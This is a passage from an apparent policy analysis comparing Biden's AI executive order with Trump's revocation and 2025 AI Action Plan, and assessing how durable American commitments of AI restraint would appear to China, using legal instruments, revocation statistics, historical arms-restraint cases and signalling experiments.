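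Section 11, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", required the Secretary of State to build an international framework for managing AI's risks and benefits, and to develop common regulatory principles for foreign nations. This work was limited to areas outside the military and intelligence, and the section contained no offer to negotiate about weapons.

### The revocation and the order that followed it

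Trump repealed Order 14110, as the Republican platform had promised, with one line in a longer order. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda in a lettered list. Order 14110 is item (ggg), the 59th of the 78.

On his first day, Trump revoked Order 14110, which required companies to report, but left in place Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office to speed up the building of data centres and power supply for AI. The 78 that Trump revoked that day included several other orders Biden had signed in the same month. Trump revoked Order 14141 only on 23 July 2025, when he signed his own order on data centres.

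The rescission order also started two reviews. Trump told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked documents and rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. The National Security Advisor had until 6 March 2025 to review Biden's security memoranda.

On 23 January Trump signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The text in the Federal Register makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The opening paragraph criticizes ideological bias and "engineered social agendas" in AI systems. The order does not mention China, and it mentions safety only in the quoted title of Biden's order.

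The opening paragraph also says that the order revokes existing AI policies, but the sections that follow don't revoke any. They set up the review of measures agencies had taken under Order 14110. Three presidential advisers were to identify any that obstructed the new policy of dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose doing so where the law required a longer procedure.

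Trump told agencies that could not drop a measure at once to grant every exemption it allowed in the meantime. Lawfully repealing a rule may take many months, but if the rule allows exemptions, companies could stop complying long before then. A foreign government that counted on slow repeal to preserve an American safeguard would also have to check whether the safeguard allows exemptions.

Officials could keep one of Biden's precautions under the review by arguing that it was compatible with American dominance, so safety measures were not suspect in themselves. Several precautions survived.

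### What lapsed, what agencies rewrote and what survived

The reporting duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order. Commerce had been given 90 days to impose it, so it may have applied for less than a year. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports a regular requirement, but it had not issued a final version before the revocation, so the rule never took effect.

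Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require reports from AI companies. While the Act remains in force, a later president could try to use it to demand reports again. The Action Plan lists the Act among the sources of money and authority for investing in drones, robots and other new manufacturing.

Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI. The replacements are "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust" and "Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government". According to the Action Plan, they cut back onerous rules from the Biden years. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

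NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that several parts of Order 14110 relied on, also remained in place after the revocation. The Action Plan recommends removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change, but does not propose withdrawing the framework or its advice on testing.

The research computing pilot also continued, and the plan recommends giving it more private-sector computing power, data and models. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the plan annotated by researchers, Vivek Chilukuri traces the pilot to a 2020 bill and says both parties have supported it since. It therefore probably survived more because of Congress than because of Order 14110.

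The October 2024 national security memorandum remained in effect after Trump revoked Order 14110. But it was subject to the National Security Advisor's review, and arguably also to the review in Order 14179, because agencies had drafted it on Order 14110's instructions. For at least those first weeks, nobody in Beijing could tell whether the main American policy on military and intelligence uses of AI would last. Trump signed his own directive on the subject in June 2026.

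### What the Action Plan asked the government to do

Order 14179 required an action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025, and the White House published it on 23 July. The plan has 30 headings under three "pillars", with 15 on innovation, eight on infrastructure, and seven on international diplomacy and security.

The innovation pillar first recommends that the government ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, and that every agency then identify, revise or repeal such rules. Agencies would also consider each state's AI laws before awarding AI funding. Chilukuri observes in CNAS's commentary that the administration was using funding to seek much the same effect as the rejected freeze on state AI laws. He thinks how strongly this would deter states depends on how much spending officials decide to call "AI-related".

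Under the same pillar, the Defense Department would list the tasks it could automate and, where the automation worked, switch them to AI permanently as fast as practicable. It would also arrange priority access to commercial computing power for national emergencies. These measures would speed up the military use of AI, which a rival might fear more than another commercial model.

The infrastructure pillar is mostly about electricity and construction. It recommends exempting typical data-centre work from detailed environmental review, offering federal land for building, and keeping open power stations that would otherwise close. It also recommends data centres for military and intelligence work, built to withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. The diplomacy pillar recommends exporting to friendly countries and tightening controls on what adversaries can buy.

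### The race and China's place in it

The plan opens with a statement from Trump that it is a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction then compares the AI race to the space race, uses the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", and ends by calling the plan a roadmap to victory.

Yet the plan never defines when the race would be won. It does not mention artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could match people at most mental work, and it sets no target for how capable American models should become. Its clearest account of winning is the passage about having the largest AI "ecosystem", which would also let a country set global standards. That would be a contest over customers, chips and technical standards as well as the most powerful model. A government could compete hard in it and still delay a particular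 model that it thought dangerous.

However, the plan calls for the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems, so Beijing could not assume that the race was only commercial. The plan might also worry allies. Chilukuri sees a tension between announcing American dominance and asking other countries to build on American technology, since some of them already fear depending on it.

The plan names China in only three places. It recommends that CAISI test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It contrasts stagnant American power capacity with China's rapid expansion of its grid. It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and that American diplomats should "counter authoritarian influence" in the bodies that set those standards.

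Elsewhere the plan refers to foreign adversaries, strategic rivals and countries of concern, and most readers would take these to mean mainly China. It recommends using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips have not reached such countries. It proposes export controls on components of chip-making machines, whereas existing controls mainly cover complete systems. It also suggests tariffs to discourage allies from selling adversaries what the United States withholds. Under the plan, intelligence agencies would collect more information on foreign frontier AI projects.

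These passages call for China to do without things but do not suggest that the United States would hold back in return. The plan does not propose talks with Beijing about AI risks.

### The safety work the plan kept

The Action Plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The tests would cover much the same risks as the red-team reports that Order 14110 required, but participation would be voluntary.

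The Action Plan justifies the tests on the grounds that American models currently lead the world, so the dangers in them show what foreign adversaries will soon have. The tests would therefore help Washington prepare for Chinese models as well as check American ones. The plan does not provide for delaying an American model that does badly.

The Action Plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. The programme would cover *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a model), *control* (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against deliberate attempts to mislead a model. CSET's recap gives prominence to this programme and to an "AI hackathon" in which outside experts would look for weaknesses in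 AI systems.

The plan's interpretability programme does little to show Beijing that the United States would hold back, although CSET had earlier offered investment in interpretable models as an example of a costly signal. The plan says that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, and that understanding them better would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". A government that wanted to put AI into as many weapons as possible would fund the same research. The programme could still make everyone safer, because armed forces that understand their systems are less likely to cause an accident.

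The Action Plan is stricter than Order 14110 on biosecurity. Some companies make DNA to order, and an attacker might buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen from them. Biden's order had agencies require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, but suppliers could attest to their own compliance. The Action Plan recommends requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also calls for a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and for work with allies to spread screening abroad. These measures would burden laboratories and DNA suppliers but would not slow the training of any large language model.

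The plan also keeps several less prominent precautions. The Defense Department would continue refining its frameworks for responsible AI. Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI security. Government teams that respond to cyber incidents would prepare for failures of AI systems.

### The three compared

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies, and AGORA classes Order 14110 the same way. Most of the order's provisions fit that description, but the shared label obscures the difference that mattered most to AI developers, which was that only the order could compel them to act. The table treats the two January 2025 orders together because both concern the revocation.

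| | Order 14110 | The revocation: Orders 14148 and 14179 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Federal agencies, developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters | Federal agencies | Nobody directly, though it assigns recommendations to agencies |
| To do what? | Companies report training, security measures and test results. Agencies write guidance, study risks and propose rules for cloud providers. | Stop carrying out Order 14110, review what agencies did under it and write an action plan | Remove rules that hinder AI, speed up construction, promote exports, tighten export controls and test models for security risks |
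| How is it enforced? | The Defense Production Act for company reports, and the president's authority over officials for the rest | The president's authority over officials | Through whatever orders, budgets and rules follow |
| For how long? | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | Until a president revokes or replaces them | No end date, but it describes its goals as "near-term" |
| Does it slow American AI? | Very little: companies had paperwork but needed no approval | No: they removed duties | No: it aims to speed up both building and use |

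### The case for a reversal

The evidence for a reversal is strongest on the oversight of companies. Order 14110 required developers to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" and started a process for making safety guidelines compulsory in critical infrastructure. The Action Plan instead offers developers a partnership and has agencies look for rules to repeal.

The two documents also take opposite approaches to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Biden's order encouraged the commission to consider using its powers, including rulemaking, to protect competition, consumers and workers from harm by AI. The Action Plan recommends reviewing all investigations the commission opened under Biden, and seeking to change or set aside past orders and settlements that unduly burden AI innovation. Companies could therefore expect less enforcement over past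 conduct as well as fewer duties in future.

For Beijing, the change in diplomacy may have mattered more. Biden's order looked forward to promoting safety principles with competitors and developing common rules with other countries. The Action Plan says too many international bodies have advocated burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct. It supports cooperation among "like-minded nations", which would presumably exclude China. Chinese officials hoping to discuss common limits on AI could cite a passage in the order that welcomed the idea, but the plan contains nothing similar.

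### The case for continuity

One argument for continuity between Biden's and Trump's AI policies is that Order 14110 did not limit the size of models, so Trump had no such limit to remove. Both presidents also wanted the United States to lead in AI and expected private companies to do most of the work.

Biden's order and the Action Plan also shared many practical measures. The order had the Energy Department develop AI tools to streamline permitting, and the Action Plan would extend such a tool to more agencies. Both gave NIST a central role in testing AI. Both addressed the risk that foreigners might steal American models, though the order made companies report how they protected their model weights, while the Action Plan has the government help companies protect them.

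The two administrations were closer on models with published weights than their language suggests. The Action Plan praises these models and lets developers decide whether to release them. Caleb Withers notes in a CNAS commentary that a Commerce Department agency also recognised their benefits in a 2024 report, and found too little evidence to decide whether restrictions would ever be appropriate. He writes that the plan arguably leaves that question open too.

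Biden's order did more than the Action Plan to compete for foreign talent. It included a long passage on attracting foreign AI experts to the United States through faster visas and easier residence. The Action Plan has no visa measures, despite its emphasis on dominance. A Chinese official worried about losing engineers to the United States might have found the order more threatening.

But the two presidents meant different things by leadership. Order 14110 says a leading country must also pioneer safeguards for using technology responsibly and promote them to the rest of the world. By that standard, the United States could lead partly by being careful, and its rivals could follow its example without losing. Order 14179 and the Action Plan speak of dominance, which one country can have only if the others do not. The change of word doesn't affect American companies' freedom to train models,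 but it makes an American offer of mutual restraint harder to imagine.

The texts suggest more continuity than reversal on restraint in building AI, because companies could train models of any size both before and after January 2025. Trump ended the government's power to make them report, along with the early steps towards regulation. A later president could bring back at least the reporting duty without much difficulty, by repeating Biden's instruction and again allowing 90 days to set it up.

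## How long executive commitments last: law, revocation rates and three past cases

Order 14110 lasted 448 days. A Chinese analyst might wonder whether that was unusually short for an executive commitment. The law lets a new president undo much more than past presidents have chosen to.

### What it takes to undo each instrument

How quickly a new president can reverse a policy depends on how the old one made it, according to Congressional Research Service findings quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*

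| Instrument | Who can end it | Main obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | None in law | Trump revoked Order 14110 in one line |
| Final agency rule | The agency | A new draft, public comment and reasons that satisfy a court | Replacing Obama's power-plant rule took from 2017 to 2019 |
| Statute | Congress | Majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature | The Senate failed to repeal Obama's health-care law in 2017 |
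| Executive agreement | Usually the president | Any notice period, and any statute that carries it out | Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris climate agreement, and the exit took effect in 2020 |
| Ratified treaty | In practice, the president | The notice period | George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice |

An executive order stays in force until someone acts to end it. Ben Wilhelm of the Congressional Research Service quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" an order on budget earmarks. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, as the official summary reprinted in beSpacific's *CRS* explains. Order 14110's reporting duty rested on delegated power.

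Congress can overturn a recent agency rule more quickly than the route in the table allows. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it do so by simple majorities within a limited period, if the president signs the resolution. The agency then may not issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

Even a policy set out only in a memorandum can be hard to revoke. In 2012 the Obama administration used a departmental memorandum to protect from deportation many people who had come to the country as children. Trump tried to end the programme in 2017, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 2020 because officials had not given adequate reasons or considered how much people depended on it. Those people lived in the United States and could sue, whereas a foreign government that had relied on an American AI policy would struggle to bring such a case.

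Treaties offer limited protection because a president may be able to leave one without the Senate's consent, even though joining requires a two-thirds Senate vote. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senators sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he needed their consent. China has therefore gained from a president's ability to end a treaty without the Senate. A law of December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

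Most American agreements with other countries are not treaties in the constitutional sense. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* distinguishes two types of executive agreement. Congress authorises a *congressional-executive agreement* by simple majorities, usually in advance through a broad statute. A president makes a *sole executive agreement* on his own authority and need only report it to Congress. Both bind the United States under international law just as a treaty does.

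Political commitments rank below these and bind nobody in law, so a president can drop one without breaching any legal obligation. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that such commitments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

### How often presidents revoke orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) was the first systematic study of how long executive orders last, using revocations between 1937 and 2013. It used survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. The method estimates an order's chance of being revoked in each year it remains in force, and can show whether political conditions raise or lower that chance. This avoids treating a two-year-old order as durable merely because nobody has had time to revoke it.

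*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, reports that presidents altered 50 per cent of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They amended 21 per cent, revoked 31 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders falling into more than one category.

James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee reached a much lower figure in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017). They found that later presidents had reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman's presidency to Barack Obama's, or 12 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from a single 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old ones. Pfiffner and Lee seem to leave these out, since they say George W. Bush reversed the most orders, with 64 in eight years.

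Reagan's order also complicates Thrower's results. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, found that it accounts for about 23 per cent of all the revocations in her data, although the White House described the orders it cancelled as obsolete or inactive. They corrected errors in the data, extended it to early 2021 and reran her models. Correcting the errors changed her results little. But they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero by adding or dropping control variables. The finding that held up best was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

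In a simpler test, Lowande and Poznansky then checked whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Excluding ceremonial orders, the average chance of revocation was 11 per cent. A change of party added about 4.5 percentage points. Pfiffner and Lee found a smaller difference. Presidents reversed 7.8 orders a year after a change of party and 7.1 otherwise. (Their article labels these figures as percentages, but they appear to be yearly counts.) Pfiffner and Lee suggest that party matters little on average because most orders are routine.

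An order with an 11 per cent chance of revocation in each term has about a 79 per cent chance (0.89 × 0.89) of surviving two terms. In the earlier invented example, where a new party revoked the order 90 per cent of the time, the chance was only 30 per cent. China needed to be 75 per cent sure of American restraint in that example, so its decision could depend on which figure it uses.

The average is a poor guide to an order like 14110, because the few orders that set contested policy tend to be revoked or replaced when the White House changes hands. Pfiffner and Lee trace how Richard Nixon, Carter, Reagan, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama kept replacing one another's orders on government secrecy. Presidents have also repeatedly reversed policy on foreign aid to organisations that provide abortions, which Republicans ban and Democrats allow. Once the Republican platform had promised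 to repeal Order 14110, analysts should have grouped it with these orders rather than with the thousands on pay scales and public land.

Thrower also finds, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, that orders made during conflict between the branches last longer because they are of better quality and command more agreement. Biden signed Order 14110 while Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so this finding would have wrongly suggested that the order would last longer than most. One order cannot refute a statistical tendency, but this is one of the effects that Lowande and Poznansky found to depend on the choice of control variables.

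In January 2025 Trump revoked an unusually large number of executive orders, even for a change of party. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On 20 January 2025 alone, Trump revoked 67, three more than Bush reversed in two terms on Pfiffner and Lee's count. In the revoking order, published in the Federal Register, he called this "the first of many steps", and he later signed a second list. A forecast based on the years from 1937 to 2021 would have overestimated how long orders would last.

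*Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing Congress or high public disapproval, and that both effects are strongest for outright revocations. Trump returned to office with Republican majorities in both houses, so he faced little constraint from Congress.

### What an order leaves behind

Revoking an order does not always undo what officials did under it. Lowande and Poznansky sort orders by whether their results are hard to reverse, as when the government sells land, moves equipment or releases secrets. Presidents have revoked 21 per cent of the orders with hard-to-reverse results and 30 per cent of the others. After allowing for political conditions, the difference in revocation rates in the next term is about 6.6 percentage points.

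In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. They did so within six months. The Defense Department scrapped much of the equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard blew up old vehicles in target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on the supply of equipment because much of what had been recalled no longer existed.

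The same mechanism can also keep a president who wants restraint from achieving it. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison on his second full day in office and gave officials a year to do it. The prison was still open when he left office, largely because George W. Bush had already filled it with men the government could not easily try or send elsewhere.

This suggests that AI orders that speed up construction tend to outlast orders that restrain it. Data centres built on federal land remain if the next president changes the policy, but a requirement that companies report their training runs has an effect only while somebody enforces it. Lowande and Poznansky also find that orders with lasting physical results have become rarer, falling from most orders until the early 1950s to about one in five since Reagan.

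An order can also last by creating supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* models a president who acts alone to help a weak interest group, which then becomes strong enough to defend the policy. Data-centre builders and chip exporters could defend Trump's orders in this way. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, created paperwork for companies, which had much more political influence than the safety researchers who valued the reports.

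### Treaties, executive agreements and planned endings

Nyarko compared the survival of 7,966 American agreements that the State Department listed as in force between 1982 and 2012. About 5 per cent were treaties. He estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. The difference remained after he allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and the balance of power in the Senate.

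Nyarko argues that a president shows commitment by making the effort to win two-thirds of the Senate, so a treaty should be a stronger sign of commitment when the president has less support there. His estimates lean that way. A treaty's risk of ending in any year was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when support was low, and about 31 per cent when it was high. He calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period could ratify a treaty without votes from the other party.

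However, an agreement can end because the parties have completed what they agreed to do. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, notes that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States signed four agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus crops, each with its own list of goods. Under Nyarko's method, these would look like repeated failures, although the cooperation continued throughout.

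Koremenos thinks short agreements can even be more reliable. In 1962, coffee-exporting countries disagreed about quotas because African producers expected to grow and Brazil wanted to keep its share. They settled on an agreement that would expire, and renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Koremenos's random sample of international agreements includes 76 that involve the United States. Among these, the executive agreements cover less predictable subjects than the others and are more likely to have an end date.

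Her criticism weakens the case that treaties are inherently more durable, but does not rule it out. It also matters for AI, where nobody can say what a limit of 10^26 operations will mean in five years. Washington and Beijing might both find it easier to keep a one-year limit on training runs, renewable if each had honoured it, than a permanent one that soon made no sense. A one-year limit would also commit the next president to less. Koremenos adds that monitoring lets each side respond to a breach in kind, even without formal penalties. The two governments would lose that advantage under a short-term agreement that neither could monitor.

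### Polarization and the reliability of promises

Political scientists used to count the stability of democracies as an advantage in diplomacy. If the main parties broadly agree on foreign policy, a rival can expect a promise to outlast the leader who made it. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that this consensus has worn away. Polarization makes it harder for a president to win the other party's votes for a treaty, and it makes policy swing further when a new president takes office.

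The two effects reinforce each other. A president who cannot get 67 senators to approve a treaty turns to executive instruments, which the next president can easily cancel. In the first 100 days of his second term, Trump signed 143 executive orders, while Congress enacted five new laws. A rival then sees the United States making more policy through its least durable instruments, at a time when a change of party is most likely to reverse it.

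In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, published in 2022, Rachel Myrick found that drawing people's attention to American polarization made them think worse of the relationship between the two countries. In her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), she argues that extreme partisanship makes it harder for a democracy to keep its foreign policy steady, send credible signals to adversaries and keep its commitments to allies. British citizens are friendlier to Washington than Chinese officials are, so her experiment shows at most that worry about American polarization extends beyond specialists.

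Polarization need not undermine every promise, because a change of party makes little difference to policies that both parties support. Republicans and Democrats have both backed export controls on advanced chips for China, for example. Beijing might therefore reasonably expect American hostility on AI to last longer than American restraint, which lacks steady bipartisan support.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

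On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would not build, deploy or use biological weapons and would confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. He acted without a vote in Congress and recorded the decision in a national security memorandum, which any successor could have withdrawn. A few months later he extended the policy to toxins.

The Army then destroyed its stocks. In 1971 and 1972, workers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas disposed of the germs intended for use against people, and part of the Army's laboratory complex at Fort Detrick in Maryland switched to cancer research. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The United States ratified it in 1975, and Congress made breaches a crime in 1990, so both a treaty and a statute came to back the original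 executive decision.

The Soviet Union also signed the convention but secretly expanded its own programme. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after he toured American sites, including Pine Bluff, in December 1991, nearly twenty years after the United States had destroyed its stocks.

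American intelligence may have fed that suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued, hoping that the Soviets would waste money on their own programme. It is hard to establish how much effect this had. The CIA did breach Nixon's order on a tiny scale, keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975.

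Disbelief may not fully explain Soviet conduct. A Soviet leader who fully trusted Nixon could still have wanted a weapon that his rival had given up, and the convention provided no inspections to catch him. The conduct fits either motive, and Alibek's account shows only what people inside the programme believed or told themselves.

Nixon's decision was also not very strong evidence of restraint, because a competitive government might have made the same choice. His advisers doubted that germ weapons had much military use for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and he had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring them.

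### Bush and Gorbachev withdraw nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would bring home and destroy American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-based missiles. He also said he would remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take strategic bombers off alert. Eight days later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps. Bush and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin each added to them in January 1992. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

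Bush made his pledge without a treaty, a Senate vote or inspections because he wanted to act quickly, and negotiating a treaty could have taken years. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev the month before, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon be independent. By the middle of 1992, the United States had finished withdrawing the weapons covered by Bush's pledge from overseas bases and ships, and Russia had moved the Soviet tactical weapons back to its own territory.

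Moscow could see some of this, such as bombers standing down from alert, but not what was inside a ship's magazine. Where they could not check, each leader relied on the other's strong interest in following through. Gorbachev wanted those warheads under firm control even more than Bush did, and American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved.

No American president has cancelled the initiatives, though Washington has repeatedly accused Russia of failing to complete its side. The first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, which would reverse part of Bush's restraint if deployed on submarines. The Biden administration tried to drop the missile, but Congress required the Pentagon to develop it.

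### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal, but Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. The State Department told Congress that it was a set of political commitments, neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Nyarko mentions it as one of two recent deals that scholars struggle to fit into the usual categories.

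In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel "with the stroke of a pen" a nuclear deal that Congress had not approved. Majorities in both houses opposed the deal that September, but the Senate opponents were too few to force a vote on rejecting it.

Iran went ahead and made physical concessions. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors checked the work. In return, Obama suspended American sanctions, mainly through waivers that a president had to keep renewing.

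Trump had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal. On 8 May 2018 he left it and brought back the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the agreed ceiling of 3.67 per cent.

The United States did not promise to give up a weapon in the Iran deal, so the case is better evidence of whether a president's promise lasts than of American restraint. On that question it may be the most relevant of the three cases for Beijing, because China was a party to the deal and Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil had to deal with the returning sanctions. It was also a clear case of type shift, because Obama's sincerity could not protect the deal once voters had replaced him.

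### What the cases suggest

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Iran deal, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Presidential announcement and memorandum | Parallel presidential announcements | Political commitment and sanctions waivers |
| Later or wider backing | Treaty and criminal statute | None in law, but military support | Security Council resolution, with Congress opposed |
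| Physical American steps | Destroyed stocks | Withdrew and destroyed warheads | None that were hard to reverse |
| Rival's response | Signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Announced matching steps within eight days | Made physical cuts under inspection |
| Survival of the American commitment | Still in force | Mostly in force after 35 years | Less than three years |

At first sight, legal form explains little of this pattern. All three commitments began with a president acting alone, and two have lasted for decades, including the 1991 initiatives, which never acquired any legal backing. Trump could leave the Iran deal just by letting the sanctions return. The two commitments that lasted involved destroying or removing weapons, so a successor who wanted to reverse them would have had to ask Congress for money, reopen production and explain why.

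Reciprocity seems to have helped in 1991, since each side's withdrawals gave the other a reason to continue. But it did not save the Iran deal, which Trump left because he thought the deal itself was bad, even though Iran had complied. A rival can make cheating less attractive by responding in kind, but it has less influence over a new president who would rather have no deal.

The cases also show that whether a promise lasts is separate from whether the rival believes it. Nixon's promise lasted, although leaders of the Soviet programme did not believe it. Iran trusted Obama's promise enough to pour concrete into a reactor, but the promise did not last. Either mistake could harm China. Wrongly dismissing American restraint would lead it to race unnecessarily, while wrongly relying on that restraint would lead it to give up ground it could not quickly recover.

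Three cases cannot show which of these features made commitments last. Presidents tend to destroy weapons they no longer value, so the 1969 and 1991 commitments may have lasted because nobody wanted the weapons back, rather than because of the physical steps taken. Polarization could also explain all three outcomes, since the two successes came before it was sharpest and the failure came after. Another possible explanation is the military's agreement, which Nixon and the elder Bush largely had.

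The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had the Senate's consent and physical limits on both sides, but George W. Bush still left it after thirty years because he wanted missile defences that it prohibited. This suggests that a commitment of any legal form is in danger whenever the thing given up becomes valuable again. Frontier AI models are already valuable, and their developers expect them to become more so.

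### A model is not a stockpile

If an AI company announced that it had deleted a dangerous model, no inspector could establish that every copy was gone, because a model is a file that anyone with access could have copied beforehand. The engineers would also still know how to train another. Nixon faced a milder version of this problem when he renounced biological weapons, because germs can be regrown from a small sample. This helps explain why the Soviets could go on suspecting him.

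Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make a feared action difficult or impossible later, which is what destroying a stockpile is meant to do. For AI, Washington might promise that its systems lacked a dangerous ability or would refuse to use it. Beijing would have to confirm this for every powerful system it knew about and confirm that there were no others. Even for a known system, one inspection would not be enough, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

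It is even harder to show that a model is not being trained. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a satellite picture would not show whether training had paused. An on-site inspector might do better, but companies would worry about exposing their methods to a competitor.

Chips and data centres are the parts of AI most like warheads. Rivals can see a large data centre, and a government could leave one unbuilt or dismantle one in front of witnesses. That would cost far more than Nixon's renunciation did, because the same chips serve hospitals, banks and software firms. The higher cost would make it better evidence of restraint, but also much harder for a president to do.

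## Experiments on whether observers believe promises of restraint

If signalling theory is right, dismantling a data centre should reassure China more than a reporting rule would, because it costs more. In December 2017, Quek tested whether observers respond to cost as the theory predicts, using 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X was threatening Country Z with war over territory, and that X's threat carried one of four kinds of cost: sunk, installment, reducible or tied-hands. Quek set the cost at 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

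| Kind of cost | Average rating at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A high sunk cost raised the average rating by 0.85 points compared with a threat that carried no cost, and a high tied-hands cost raised it by 0.46. The 0.35-point rise for high installment costs could have been chance. Low costs of these three kinds did not raise the rating. It fell slightly, but that could also have been chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because the sender has visibly chosen not to take on a higher cost. Only reducible costs, which X got back if it did as it said, raised the rating even when they were low.

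Order 14110 imposed a light burden, and a Chinese analyst could easily think of heavier ones that Biden had passed over, such as a licence requirement or a cap on model size. If people judge promises of restraint as these volunteers judged threats, the order may have earned Washington no more trust than a speech would have.

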